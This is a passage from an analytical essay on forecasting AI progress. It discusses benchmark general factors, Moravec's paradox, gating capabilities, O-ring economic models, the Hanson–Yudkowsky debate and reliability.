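A better test would use a benchmark that measures something unusual and is absent from the training data. If the general factor is one deep ability, scores on that benchmark should still follow it. Burnham points out that outsiders can't tell what is unusual for a model, because they don't know what it was trained on. Tests on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, so the well-known unusual tests are a biased sample. The picture puzzles that Haznitrama and colleagues found almost unrelated to standard benchmarks are a candidate, but the study compared too few models to provide much evidence.

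*AGC-Bench* (2026) found that a common factor explained 81.5 percent of the variance in 83 models' scores across six creative fields. After a correction for fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, a common factor still explained 76.8 percent. Creative tasks therefore seem to share something that this measure of reasoning does not capture. This is some evidence against reasoning being the one underlying ability, though a broader ability could still underlie both reasoning and creativity.

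### What the factor can't forecast

Progress need not be slow in the contingent world. Burnham expects that, with enough data and computing power, developers could keep improving models at almost everything in either world. But in the contingent world they have to pay for each improvement, so broad progress depends on continued investment.

Tasks that no model can do are a separate problem, because the general factor does not reflect them. Lewis notes in *General capability* (2026) that benchmarks also tend to omit such tasks, since people choose benchmarks that distinguish among current and near-future models.

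Suppose a new benchmark has a slope of 0.1 on Epoch AI's index, and the best model, with a capability of 174, scores below 1 percent. The benchmark's difficulty could then be anything above about 220. From GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5.2, the record capability rose by about 19 points a year. At that pace, a model would reach 50 percent in about two and a half years if the difficulty is 220, and in about twelve years if it is 400. Both estimates also assume that general capability is enough for the task. If the task needs an ability that nobody has worked on, models could reach a capability of 220 or 400 and still score zero.

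## Moravec's paradox and the link between human and machine difficulty

When no model can do a task yet, benchmark scores help little in predicting when one will, so people tend to judge by how hard the task is for a person. The standard warning against this is Moravec's paradox, the observation that many things that are hard for people are easy for machines, and vice versa.

### Moravec's observation and his explanation

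In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to get computers to perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perceiving and moving. *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) describes how researchers found this out in the early 1970s, when laboratories at MIT and Stanford connected cameras and mechanical arms to their computers. Programs that only reasoned were already about as good as college freshmen, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often failed altogether.

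Moravec explained the paradox through evolution. Our ancestors survived for hundreds of millions of years by seeing and moving, so large parts of the brain became very efficient at both. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and in absolute terms we are not very good at it. We overlook our skill at seeing and moving because everybody has it. Before computers, nobody could do better than us at abstract thought, so we overrated our ability.

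Moravec also thought that machines lacked computing power. In 1991 he estimated that the average computer was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, but a million times less capable at perceiving and moving. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, estimated the whole brain's computing power at about 100 trillion instructions a second and expected machines to match common human skills as computers approached that figure. A single AI chip now has roughly that much computing power, but robots still can't do what most ten-year-olds can do in a kitchen, so machines lacked more than computing power.

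### Opposed, unrelated or weakly related

Moravec compared two groups of tasks. The popular version of the paradox covers every task, and people use it to make at least three different claims: that human and machine difficulty are inversely related, unrelated, or only weakly related.

Each claim corresponds to a different correlation between difficulty for people and difficulty for machines. The table uses made-up correlations to show what each would mean for a forecaster who picks two tasks at random and bets that machines will master the one people find easier before the other. It assumes that both kinds of difficulty follow bell curves and that machines master tasks in order of how hard the tasks are for machines.

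| Claim | Correlation | Chance of winning the bet | Tasks that fall last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed | −0.8 | 20% | Mostly those people find easiest |
| Unrelated | 0 | 50% | Easy and hard ones about equally |
| Weakly related | 0.3 | 60% | More hard ones than easy ones, but plenty of both |

If human and machine difficulty were opposed, human difficulty would be an excellent guide, because a forecaster could rank tasks by how hard people find them and reverse the list. Everything that takes a doctorate would come first, and laundry and plumbing would come last. The other two claims are much less useful, and hard to tell apart without a large sample of tasks.

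### The missing half of the table

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody had ever tested the paradox. Testing it would mean rating a sample of tasks by how hard each is for people and for machines, then plotting the results. He thinks the paradox survives because AI researchers pay attention to only half of the tasks. Most of the examples in this table are his.

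| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | Judging how bright a picture is, playing tic-tac-toe | Playing soccer, folding clothes |
| **Hard for people** | Searching the web, multiplying ten-digit numbers | Predicting stock prices, reading undeciphered scripts |

Every day programmers solve thousands of problems that are easy for both humans and machines, and nobody remarks on it. Few serious researchers work on problems that are hard for both, because they expect to get nowhere. Soccer is interesting because we know it is possible and machines can't yet play it well, and web search is interesting because it is so useful. If we discuss only problems like these two, which are easy for one and hard for the other, human and machine difficulty will look opposed.

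This effect can be strong enough to reverse a correlation. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, 40 are easy for both people and machines, 40 are hard for both, 10 are easy only for people, and 10 are easy only for machines. If we score easy as 0 and hard as 1, the correlation between human and machine difficulty is 0.6. Now suppose that people talk about all 20 of the surprising tasks, where human and machine difficulty differ, but only 4 of the other 80 (2 that are easy for both and 2 that are hard for both). Among the tasks they talk about, the correlation is −0.67.

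Narayanan explains how people could come to believe that human and machine difficulty are opposed even if that were false, but the argument doesn't establish the true correlation. There may not be one, because nobody has a list of all tasks, and anyone could raise the figure by adding a million trivial ones like judging brightness. A forecaster cares about a narrower set, the tasks that people do and machines can't do yet, so it is reasonable for a forecaster to leave out easy sums and undeciphered scripts.

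Tasks also move between the corners. Narayanan puts NP-complete problems at the bottom right and says there are strong mathematical reasons to think they will always be hard for AI. Nobody has proved this claim, and the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 removed a common reason to believe a strong version of it.

### What the measurements show

Several groups have now made the kind of comparison Narayanan asked for, though only on particular sets of tasks. Wang, Insulla and Montanari (2026), in *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems*, gave 100 puzzles of five kinds to people recruited online and to three language models. They measured difficulty for people by how long they took, and for models by how many tokens they generated while reasoning.

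Among puzzles of the same kind, human and machine difficulty correlated at 0.59 to 0.72 on average, about as strongly as difficulty correlated between models. When Wang and colleagues pooled all five kinds, the correlation became negative, between −0.51 and −0.32. People took longest on puzzles that involve combining four numbers to make 24, which were the easiest kind for every model. Mazes were the hardest kind for the models but easier than average for people. So people who judged by their own difficulty could predict quite well which of two mazes would be harder for a model, but would do worse than chance comparing mazes with arithmetic.

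A study at MIT found the opposite when it compared different kinds of problem. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, people and reasoning models worked on seven kinds, and the ones that took people longest also took the models the most tokens. Arithmetic was the least demanding for both, and puzzles with coloured grids the most. The two studies probably disagree about arithmetic because making 24 requires a search and an ordinary sum does not. Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) objected in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment* that the MIT result doesn't show that models reason as people do. That objection matters for psychology, but a forecaster only needs the correlation to hold for the tasks being forecast.

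On exam questions, the link between human and machine difficulty is positive but weak. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared the results of more than 20 models with those of students on four exams. The correlation was 0.39 for school mathematics, about 0.3 for two tests of reading and writing, and only 0.13 for the US medical licensing exam. On the medical exam, 70 percent of the questions that students found hardest were answered correctly by more than 90 percent of the models, but so were 76 percent of all the questions. The exam was so easy for most of the models that it can't show much about which questions are hard for them.

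The answer also depends on how researchers measure human difficulty. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) ranked questions by the results of thousands of models and found little or no correlation with most human measures, such as a question's intended school grade. These measures are judgements about the questions rather than records of how people did on them. Yet in *RIDE* (2025), similar ratings of competition mathematics problems correlated moderately with the models' accuracy, at about −0.5.

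Computer tasks show a similar pattern. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) sorts its tasks by how long they take a skilled person. Of the tasks that took over two hours, 76 percent were hard for AI agents, compared with 57 percent of those that took between half an hour and two hours and 44 percent of shorter ones. Human time is therefore some guide to what agents find hard, as it is for METR's time horizons, but an imperfect one. Many of the short tasks that were hard for agents needed a quick look at the screen. A person can close a moving pop-up without thinking, whereas an agent that sees only occasional screenshots often misses it.

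Social reasoning has exceptions of the same kind. *CogToM* (2026) tests whether models can work out what people think and feel. On most tasks, models did well where two human experts agreed on the answers and badly where the experts disagreed. But in one group of tasks, the experts agreed more than 90 percent of the time, while the models' average scores were between 30 and 80 percent.

Together, these results best fit a weak positive link between human and machine difficulty. Nearly all comparisons within one kind of task show a positive link. Comparisons across kinds can show a positive or negative one, depending on which kinds the researchers happened to choose.

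### People and models on the same scale

Epoch AI's index scores every model on a single scale. This works less well when people are included, because the average person can do better than a model on one test and worse than the same model on another, and a single number for general capability can't show both. The average person scores 77 percent on ARC-AGI's visual puzzles, on which many models long did very badly. On GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option graduate-level science questions, highly educated people from other fields score 22 percent, which is worse than guessing, while the best model in the data scores 95 percent.

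A September 2026 extension of the index uses four abilities instead of one. The formula multiplies each of a test-taker's abilities by the benchmark's weight for that ability and adds up the results. As in the original index, the expected score depends on how far this total exceeds the benchmark's difficulty. A test-taker can therefore make up for a weakness in one ability with strength in another.

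The developers treated nine groups of people as extra test-takers, from average adults to committees of experts. They then named the four abilities after the benchmarks that depended on each most purely:

| Ability | Typical benchmarks | Best models compared with people, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Graduate-level science questions | Above every human group |
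| Agentic capabilities | Remote Labor Index, software tasks | About level with skilled generalists |
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract visual puzzles | Probably above the average person, below most other groups |
| Older question-answering | Reading and common-sense tests | Unknown, because nobody ran these tests on recent models |

The first row partly reflects breadth of knowledge. An expert in chemistry may know little biology, whereas a single model was trained on text about both. Recalling facts across a field is also a small part of doing science.

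Only 6 percent of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark have a score, or about six scores for each test-taker. Quite different sets of abilities therefore explain the scores equally well, and repeated runs of the calculation gave different answers. The developers had to add two assumptions, that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that new models in a family usually improve on old ones. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, and in those runs the best models were still below the average person on abstract puzzles. The exact rankings therefore depend on the calculation, but the contrast between science questions and puzzles doesn't, because it is visible in the raw scores.

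The human lead on puzzles has since shrunk. On the index's trend, models would reach expert level by spring 2027. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 percent on ARC-AGI-2, one of the benchmarks that define this ability, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The average person scores 60 percent.

### Erdil's guide to what falls late

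If the difficulty of tasks for humans is a poor guide to the order in which machines master them, there may be a better guide. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, tries to build one from Moravec's explanation of the paradox.

The argument starts with the size of the human genome, which holds less than a gigabyte of information. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, so the genome can't specify the strength of each one. Evolution must have shaped the brain's layout and its methods of learning, and each person then learns from experience. Erdil estimates that a brain has done between 10^23 and 10^25 operations by the age of 30. Leading AI systems train with at least as much computation and far more data, so where people are still better, they must be learning more efficiently.

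Erdil expects that advantage to be largest for skills that are old and that strongly affected survival, such as perceiving and moving. Basic communication is old, but being good at it brings little benefit when nobody else is, so selection for it was weaker. Research and management are too recent for evolution to have made us much better at them. Machines should therefore master a task early if evolution has done little to prepare us for it and if they can train on much more data than a person encounters in a lifetime.

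This also explains why our intuitions about difficulty mislead us. We call a task hard when the best people are far better at it than the rest. Walking and seeing look easy because evolution has brought nearly everyone close to the same high level, while mathematics looks hard because one mathematician can be ten times as productive as another. If two jobs take equally long to learn, Erdil would expect machines to first master the one with the bigger gap between typical and outstanding workers.

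Erdil expects AI to automate some work early, including the abstract parts of mathematics and science, software engineering, novels, music and digital art, and much of senior management. He expects it to replace car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons late. A job's protection depends on how much dexterity it requires, not on whether it is done in person, so teachers and pharmacists are less protected than plumbers.

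Two years later, the early list has held up well for mathematics and software. That is only modest support for the evolutionary part, because computers can also check answers easily in both subjects, which would have led to the same forecast. Novels and management would be a better test, since they are recent skills whose results a computer can't easily check. The argument also rests on a somewhat circular assumption, that evolution kept finding better designs over all that time. Erdil's evidence for this is that AI still does badly at some old skills, which is what the theory is supposed to explain. Erdil says that this evidence isn't decisive.

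Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, applied the argument to the whole US economy. Three language models rated more than 19,000 work tasks on how much people's performance varies, how much data exists, how much unspoken know-how the task needs and how much better the brain's learning methods are than a machine's. Management, science and engineering were the most exposed to automation, and maintenance, farming and construction the least. The ratings show what the theory implies for each job, but they don't test it, because Schaal's instructions to the models described the theory and nobody has checked the ratings against later automation.

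### Whether machines can reason in open-ended subjects

Narayanan doubts the evolutionary explanation. Reasoning may have evolved recently, but it builds on what animal brains learned over hundreds of millions of years, and there may be no separate skill of abstract reasoning for machines to learn. The programs Moravec praised in 1988 planned how to stack blocks under fixed rules, and such programs failed when researchers applied them to real problems. Narayanan concludes that reasoning well enough to replace experts in open-ended fields like law or scientific research is "still very much unsolved".

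The mathematical results of autumn 2026 are strong evidence that machines can reason at the level of leading researchers. They count less against Narayanan than they might seem to, because he suggests that a shortage of ways to check answers limits machine reasoning. Computers can check proofs, so on his account machines should succeed at mathematics early.

Forecasting world events is a harder case for him, since it has no fixed rules and draws on politics, economics and common sense. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published by Metaculus in December 2026, compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI systems on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points a question, which is a statistical tie. In spring 2025 they had led by 20 points. The freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index are also open-ended, and the best agent now completes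 about two-fifths of them.

"Partly solved" would therefore be fair, but "very much unsolved" is too strong. The same agent still fails on the other three-fifths, and a forecasting question gets a clear answer within months, whereas a legal strategy or a research programme may not get one for years.

### Vision, housework and driving

Computer vision used to be a favourite example of Moravec's paradox. Around 2012, programs for recognising objects suddenly became much better. Narayanan points out that most of the ideas behind them dated from the 1980s, before Moravec's book came out. Researchers had mainly lacked the use of graphics chips to train neural networks. Anyone who looked at the record in 2011 could have concluded that vision would be among the last abilities machines would gain.

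Machines can now recognise objects, read charts and describe photographs, but their visual abilities are uneven by human standards. *LEVANTE-bench* (2026) gives models the same tests as children. Models did very well on vocabulary and very badly on mental rotation, which means picking out a shape after it has turned. Children found flat shapes easier to rotate than solid ones, while models did better with solid shapes.

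Even Moravec underestimated how far reasoning would outpace physical skills such as housework. In 1991 he expected general-purpose robots that could clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals from fresh ingredients to arrive between 2000 and 2010. He expected robots to reason like people only in the 2030s, after engineers had combined them with reasoning programs that would by then be superhuman. AI has reached research mathematics ahead of that schedule, while the robots that many households own clean floors and do little else. Narayanan still treats robots that fold clothes and load dishwashers as a question about the future.

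The delay fits Erdil's account, because handling objects is an ancient skill and no collection of data on hand movements compares with the text on the web. But Narayanan warns against taking comfort from the delay, because vision looked just as hard until shortly before it improved, and a breakthrough in robotics could come as suddenly.

Driving lies somewhere in between. It relies on old skills of seeing and steering, and most adults learn it within months. Moravec wrote in 1998 that robots were already driving themselves across the country. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, has tested on public roads for more than 15 years, and its cars now give over half a million rides a week. Fortune reported in November 2026 that, in Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars were in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

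In the same month, California barred them from its freeways. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that three of the cars had driven into a construction closure on Route 101, and that similar incidents had continued after Waymo tried to fix the problem in May. Another car tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The state called this an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo, which says nobody was hurt, then stopped all its freeway rides, from Phoenix to Miami, but kept its cars running on city streets.

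Self-driving cars can fail to recognize that a line of cones means the road is closed, which a learner driver would understand, yet they avoid injuries far better than people do. How easy driving is for machines therefore depends on the part of the task, and the same is probably true of most jobs.

### What a weak link implies

Within one kind of work, it is reasonable to expect machines to master harder or longer tasks later. Across different kinds of work, ranking tasks by how hard people find them predicts the order in which machines will master them only a little better than guessing. A forecaster relies on this human ranking when arguing that machines must be close to doing plumbing because they can do research mathematics, or that they can't really do mathematics because they can't do plumbing.

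The mismatch between human and machine difficulty doesn't show that machine abilities are unrelated. Suppose a single ability underlies everything machines do, and that it has to reach level 120 for medical exams, 170 for research mathematics and 250 for laundry. As it rises, machines will master these tasks in an order that looks absurd to us. Unrelated abilities could also arrive in the human order, if developers happened to work first on the tasks people find easy.

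Across Wang and colleagues' 100 puzzles, for example, the models' difficulty rankings correlated negatively with the human ranking but at 0.76 to 0.88 with each other. Like a general factor, this agreement doesn't prove that the models share a single ability. But it shows that difficulty can follow a consistent order across machines even when that order looks erratic by human standards. We therefore can't infer from people finding laundry easy whether laundry robots would need a long effort of their own or follow quickly from a general advance.

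## The argument that a few missing capabilities hold back the rest

People who make the unlocking claim today rarely name a whole problem such as chess or language. They name a gating capability, an ability whose absence supposedly blocks many tasks at once, such as learning on the job. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, judged that AI was already halfway to AGI and that the rest would mostly take "business-as-usual research and engineering". Forecasts of this kind rest on four premises:

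- Today's failures on many different tasks share a few causes.
- Researchers can remove those causes soon.
- Removing them will fix most of the failures.
- No new obstacle of similar size will then appear.

If a forecaster gives each premise an 80 percent chance, assuming the ones above it are true, the chance that all four hold is 41 percent. Even if the argument fails, AGI could still arrive soon, because developers could close the gaps one at a time.

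### Whether the failures share causes

There is good evidence that some failures share a cause. Agents that couldn't visually check their work failed at several kinds of freelance project. Mehta and colleagues' model improved on six coding benchmarks mostly by learning to finish jobs properly.

But failures with the same name can have different causes. *35 thoughts about AGI and 1 about GPT-5* describes "sample efficiency", the ability to learn from few examples, as probably a crude label for a mix of abilities. People show it when they learn to drive in a few dozen hours, work out the rule of an ARC-AGI puzzle from two examples, settle into a new job or spot the trick that solves a mathematical problem. Machines have since become very good at the puzzles and the mathematics, but Waymo needed many years of testing to get its cars to drive. If all four depended on a single skill, we would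 expect machines to have improved at them at more similar rates.

*Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* lists six missing abilities: planning at several levels, continual learning, learning from video, learning from little data, generalising, and reliability. These overlap, since a model that generalised better would also need less data and make fewer mistakes in new situations, so the six problems may have fewer than six causes. To test this, researchers could fix one problem and see whether performance improves on tasks whose failures people had blamed on another.

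### How much shared causes change the odds

Suppose machines have a 50 percent chance of solving each of ten tasks by some date. If the tasks are independent, the chance that machines solve all ten is about 0.1 percent. If a single cause determines whether machines solve all of the tasks or none, that chance is 50 percent.

A one-factor model covers the cases in between. It gives each task a hidden score,

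Sᵢ = √ρ · F + √(1 − ρ) · Eᵢ.

F is progress that helps with every task, and Eᵢ is luck or progress that affects only task i. F and the E's are independent and follow the same bell curve, centred on zero. Machines solve a task by the date if its score is above zero, which has a probability of one half. The correlation between any two scores is ρ.

When ρ is 0.5, the two weights are equal, so machines solve task i if F is greater than −Eᵢ, which we can think of as that task's hurdle. Machines solve all ten tasks only if F is higher than all ten hurdles. F and the hurdles are eleven independent draws from the same bell curve, so each is equally likely to be the highest. The chance that machines solve all ten tasks is therefore exactly 1/11, or about 9 percent.

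F is also equally likely to come second, third or last. Every number of solved tasks from zero to ten therefore has the same probability, 1/11.

| How the tasks are linked | All ten solved | Four to six solved | None solved | Chance of the tenth, given the other nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.1% | 66% | 0.1% | 50% |
| Scores correlate at 0.5 | 9% | 27% | 9% | 91% |
| Move as one | 50% | 0% | 50% | 100% |

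The expected number of solved tasks is five in every row. Even if the scores correlate at 0.8, the chance of solving all ten is only about 23 percent, well below what it would be if a single cause determined all ten results.

Here, ρ describes how much news of progress on one unsolved task should change our forecast for another, and nobody has measured it. We can't take it from the general factor in benchmark scores, because that factor describes how existing models compare with one another.

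### Whether researchers can remove the causes soon

Recent progress favours the optimists, especially the jump in scores on the Remote Labor Index. On a scale where 100 represents full AGI, Khoja forecasts a 50 percent chance of a score of at least 95 by the end of 2028 and an 80 percent chance by the end of 2030. In a later note on his essay with Hiscott, he wrote that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast.

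The OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy said in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* describes a slow scenario in which the remaining problems need breakthroughs as large as transformers and reasoning models, and such breakthroughs come only every few years. Transformers came in 2017 and reasoning models in 2024, so at that pace two more breakthroughs would take about fourteen years.

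In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel notes that AI companies were paying for practice environments that taught models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He argues that this work is pointless if models will soon learn on the job by themselves. The spending therefore suggests that companies were not counting on such a breakthrough, though they may also have wanted better products in the meantime.

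*Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* goes further and says that language models had made no progress on any of its six problems. That claim is hard to defend now that agents plan and carry out work lasting days. But progress in basic science is hard to predict, and rapid progress on other tasks in one year is little evidence of when somebody will solve a problem that nobody has defined well.

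### Whether removing the causes would be enough

Mollick (2025), in *The Shape of AI*, borrows the term "reverse salient" from the historian Thomas Hughes. A reverse salient is the one technical or social problem that holds back a whole system. Solving it can make many uses practical at once, even if nothing else has improved.

However, one fault can hide another. Suppose an agent fails 60 of 100 projects, and in all 60 it missed a visible mistake in its own drawings. In 35 of those it also misread the client's brief. If developers fix only its ability to notice visible mistakes, its success rate rises from 40 to 65 percent, because the 35 projects with misread briefs still fail. A reviewer who recorded only the first fault in each project would have blamed the missed mistakes for all 60 failures and expected a success rate of 100 percent.

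New obstacles can also appear when better agents take on harder work. For example, agents submitting corrupt video files wasn't a concern when language models could barely write a paragraph. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) describes experiments in which AI managers run a real café and a shop, dealing with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. It lists the gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. Some obstacles are outside the AI, such as Mollick's examples of clinical trials and drug approval, which take time however clever the drug's designer is.

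The history of AI counts against the premise that no large obstacle will remain once machines gain the few missing capabilities. Machines mastered chess and then fluent language, and each success exposed another large obstacle. The best reply is that machines can now do so much that fewer tasks remain where a large obstacle could go unnoticed. This is reasonable for work on a computer, but less so for physical work, where machines have been tested much less.

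### Weak links and O-rings

Even a few missing capabilities could matter a great deal to the economy. Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model of production is named, as *The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity* (2025) recounts, after the defective seal that led to the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In the model, the qualities of all the tasks in a job multiply, so ten tasks done at 90 percent quality give a result of only 35 percent. The economist Alex Imas gives everyday examples in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, such as a drummer who is mostly on the beat.

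*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) adds that workers can shift their time to the tasks that machines leave them. Suppose a job's result is the quality of one task multiplied by the quality of another, and a worker's quality at each equals the share of the day spent on it. Splitting the day evenly gives 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. If a machine does one task with a quality of 0.4, the worker can spend all day on the other, and the result rises to 0.4, even though the machine is worse at its task than the worker was. Using the machine for both tasks would give only 0.16. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that partial automation can raise workers' incomes, and that the usual indices of exposure to AI, which add up tasks one by one, overstate how many workers it will displace.

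The order of the tasks matters too. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model a job as a sequence of steps. In their model, a firm may give AI a step that people do better if AI already does the steps on either side. Consistent with this, they find that AI is more likely to do a step in practice when it also does the neighbouring ones. If AI can't do one step in the middle of a job, people may therefore stay involved in several steps around it, and an AI that gains the missing capability can automate them all.

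Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply a weak-link model to the whole economy. Total output Y depends on the output of each task, Yᵢ:

Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)).

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how well more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is below 1, every task is essential. With σ at 0.5, the formula becomes 1/Y = Σ 1/Yᵢ. Three tasks that each produce 3 units then give a total output of 1. Infinite output from two of them would raise the total only to 3, the third task's output.

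If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of current spending, and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

| Share of spending on these tasks | Output if σ = 0.3 | Output if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (roughly all software) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times |
| 33% (half of all labour) | 1.19 times | 1.5 times |
| 95% | 3.6 times | 20 times |
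| 99% | 7.2 times | 100 times |
| 100% | No limit | No limit |

With Jones and Tonetti's value of 0.3, automating the first third of the economy adds 19 percent to output, while raising the automated share from 95 to 99 percent doubles it. Most of the gain therefore comes from closing the last gaps, and whether those gaps close together matters more than how many close on average. In the example of ten tasks, machines solve five on average however the tasks are linked, but the chance of getting the full benefit is 0.1, 9 or 50 percent, depending on the link.

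Jones and Tonetti also simulate future growth. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as computers have, growth approaches 10 percent a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. If 3 percent of tasks do, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at their work, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5 percent a year. In a slower simulation, based on private business as a whole, growth looks the same for 75 years whether or not some tasks always need people, so it would be almost no help in predicting whether machines will eventually do every task.

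*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes the disagreement between the two groups mainly to weak links. But optimists can accept weak links and still expect fast growth. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the blogger Bayesian Investor predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, expecting automation to come earlier than Jones and Tonetti do. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes another model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation is fast enough.

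The pace in Jones and Tonetti's simulations is based on the past, when people mostly automated different tasks with separate machines, and on ChatGPT's estimates of how many tasks were automated. In private business, machines were calculated to improve at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers, but halving ChatGPT's estimates reduces that difference to 0.1. If the remaining gaps in AI's capabilities share a cause, the past is also a poor guide to how quickly they will close.

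An AI could do great damage while it still lacks other capabilities. Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that an attacker needs to break only one link in a chain, so superhuman skill at software alone could be enough.

### One lump of intelligence or many parts

An older dispute involves the same disagreement about shared causes. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky began arguing on the blog Overcoming Bias about whether a single AI could improve itself fast enough to get far ahead of the rest of the world within weeks. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their exchange.

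In *Debating Yudkowsky*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson says the key issue is how "chunky and powerful" the undiscovered insights into thinking in general are. Yudkowsky expected about ten such insights, or perhaps only one or two, to take AI from below human ability to far above it. He argued that people's scores on mental tests share a common factor, and that humans completely outcompeted chimpanzees. He also thought that a machine as good as people at biology research would need a whole mind that could learn many other jobs.

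Hanson replied that the common factor could have other sources, such as differences in brain chemistry that affect everything a person does. Humans got ahead of chimpanzees by accumulating culture, and most innovation consists of many small improvements. Hanson therefore expected advanced AI to owe its abilities mainly to vast knowledge and computing power, and only in small part to new designs.

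In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, the blogger 1a3orn checked both men's predictions in 2023 and gave Hanson a slight lead. Yudkowsky was right to dismiss Cyc, which Hanson thought promising. But Yudkowsky guessed that a mind as smart as a person's could run on a 2008 desktop computer, and he expected AI designs to differ so much that improvements to one would not help the others. Hanson expected designs to converge, as they did on the transformer.

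Some readers disagreed with the scoring. One thought Hanson's view implied a lot of custom engineering for each skill, not one network trained on everything. On this point the evidence since 2023 favours Yudkowsky, because a single model can now do research mathematics, write software and complete freelance projects. But these models gained their range over several years, by training on an enormous amount of human writing, which is closer to what Hanson described. The argument that computing power matters more than new ideas is weaker than it was in 2023, because better methods probably explain much of the sudden improvement in prediction in 2026. Hanson's timeline also looks less plausible now. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he put human-level AI at least a century away.

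Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, imagined general intelligence as a collection of AI services, such as translation and image recognition, rather than a single general system. Some of these services would develop new ones. Hanson's *How Lumpy AI Services?*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, distinguishes this view from the earlier dispute over whether innovations come in large lumps. Drexler claims that tasks don't come in large lumps, so separate systems can do them efficiently. Hanson compared this to the economy, where firms usually buy what they need from other firms unless the work needs tight coordination.

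Critics thought a single system would eventually be better than separate services. Rohin Shah, whom Hanson quotes, expected the services to come first and a single system to outperform them later, because neural networks trained on a whole task usually beat systems built from parts. Thinking Complete's *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) argued that if many services need similar abilities, it is more efficient to combine them.

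Drexler later acknowledged in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years* that he had "envisioned specialized systems providing specialized services", whereas one language model could translate, write code and answer medical questions. He still saw support for his view in how developers adapt general models to particular jobs. AI Prospects' *Framework for a Hypercapable World* adds that systems with many components have become dominant. The 10,000 agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem are consistent with both accounts, because they divided the work but all drew on the same general abilities.

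Matthew Barnett gives the economic reason for this in *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*. Suppose automating each task from scratch costs $1 trillion. Ten tasks then cost $10 trillion, and companies automate them slowly, starting with the most profitable. Now suppose a general model costs $999 billion and adapting it to each task costs another $1 billion. The first task still costs $1 trillion, but all ten cost only $1.009 trillion, so companies quickly automate the other nine. Since the first task costs the same either way, we can't tell which case we are in until we see the cost of the second.

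Barnett didn't expect everything to arrive at once, because general ability improves gradually. He guessed that training a model that could automate almost everything would take between 100,000 and 10 billion times as much computation as training one that could automate a few valuable tasks. The shared part is probably smaller than in his example. Ivanov estimates that better prediction accounts for roughly half of recent progress in benchmark scores. This doesn't measure effort directly, but it suggests that adapting a general model to new work still takes far more than a thousandth of the effort.

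## Reliability as the one remaining barrier to automation

One proposal is that reliability, rather than a new skill, is the last barrier to automation. On this view, models can already do most tasks some of the time, but employers keep them out of jobs because nobody can count on them. Once their success rate passes the level employers require, many jobs would become open to automation at once. Reliability here means how consistently a system succeeds, copes with changed conditions and signals its likely failures, as distinct from its average score.

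*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic survey of more than 80,000 people, who named unreliability more often than any other concern about AI. But the argument that reliability is the one remaining barrier to automation also depends on today's failures being slips on tasks that models can do, and on different jobs requiring roughly the same success rate.

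### What small error rates do to long tasks

Suppose an agent has to get 100 steps right and has an independent 99 percent chance of success at each. It gets through all of them with probability 0.99^100, or 37 percent. At 99.9 percent per step, that probability rises to 90 percent, so an improvement that is hard to notice in a single step turns an agent that usually fails into one that usually succeeds.

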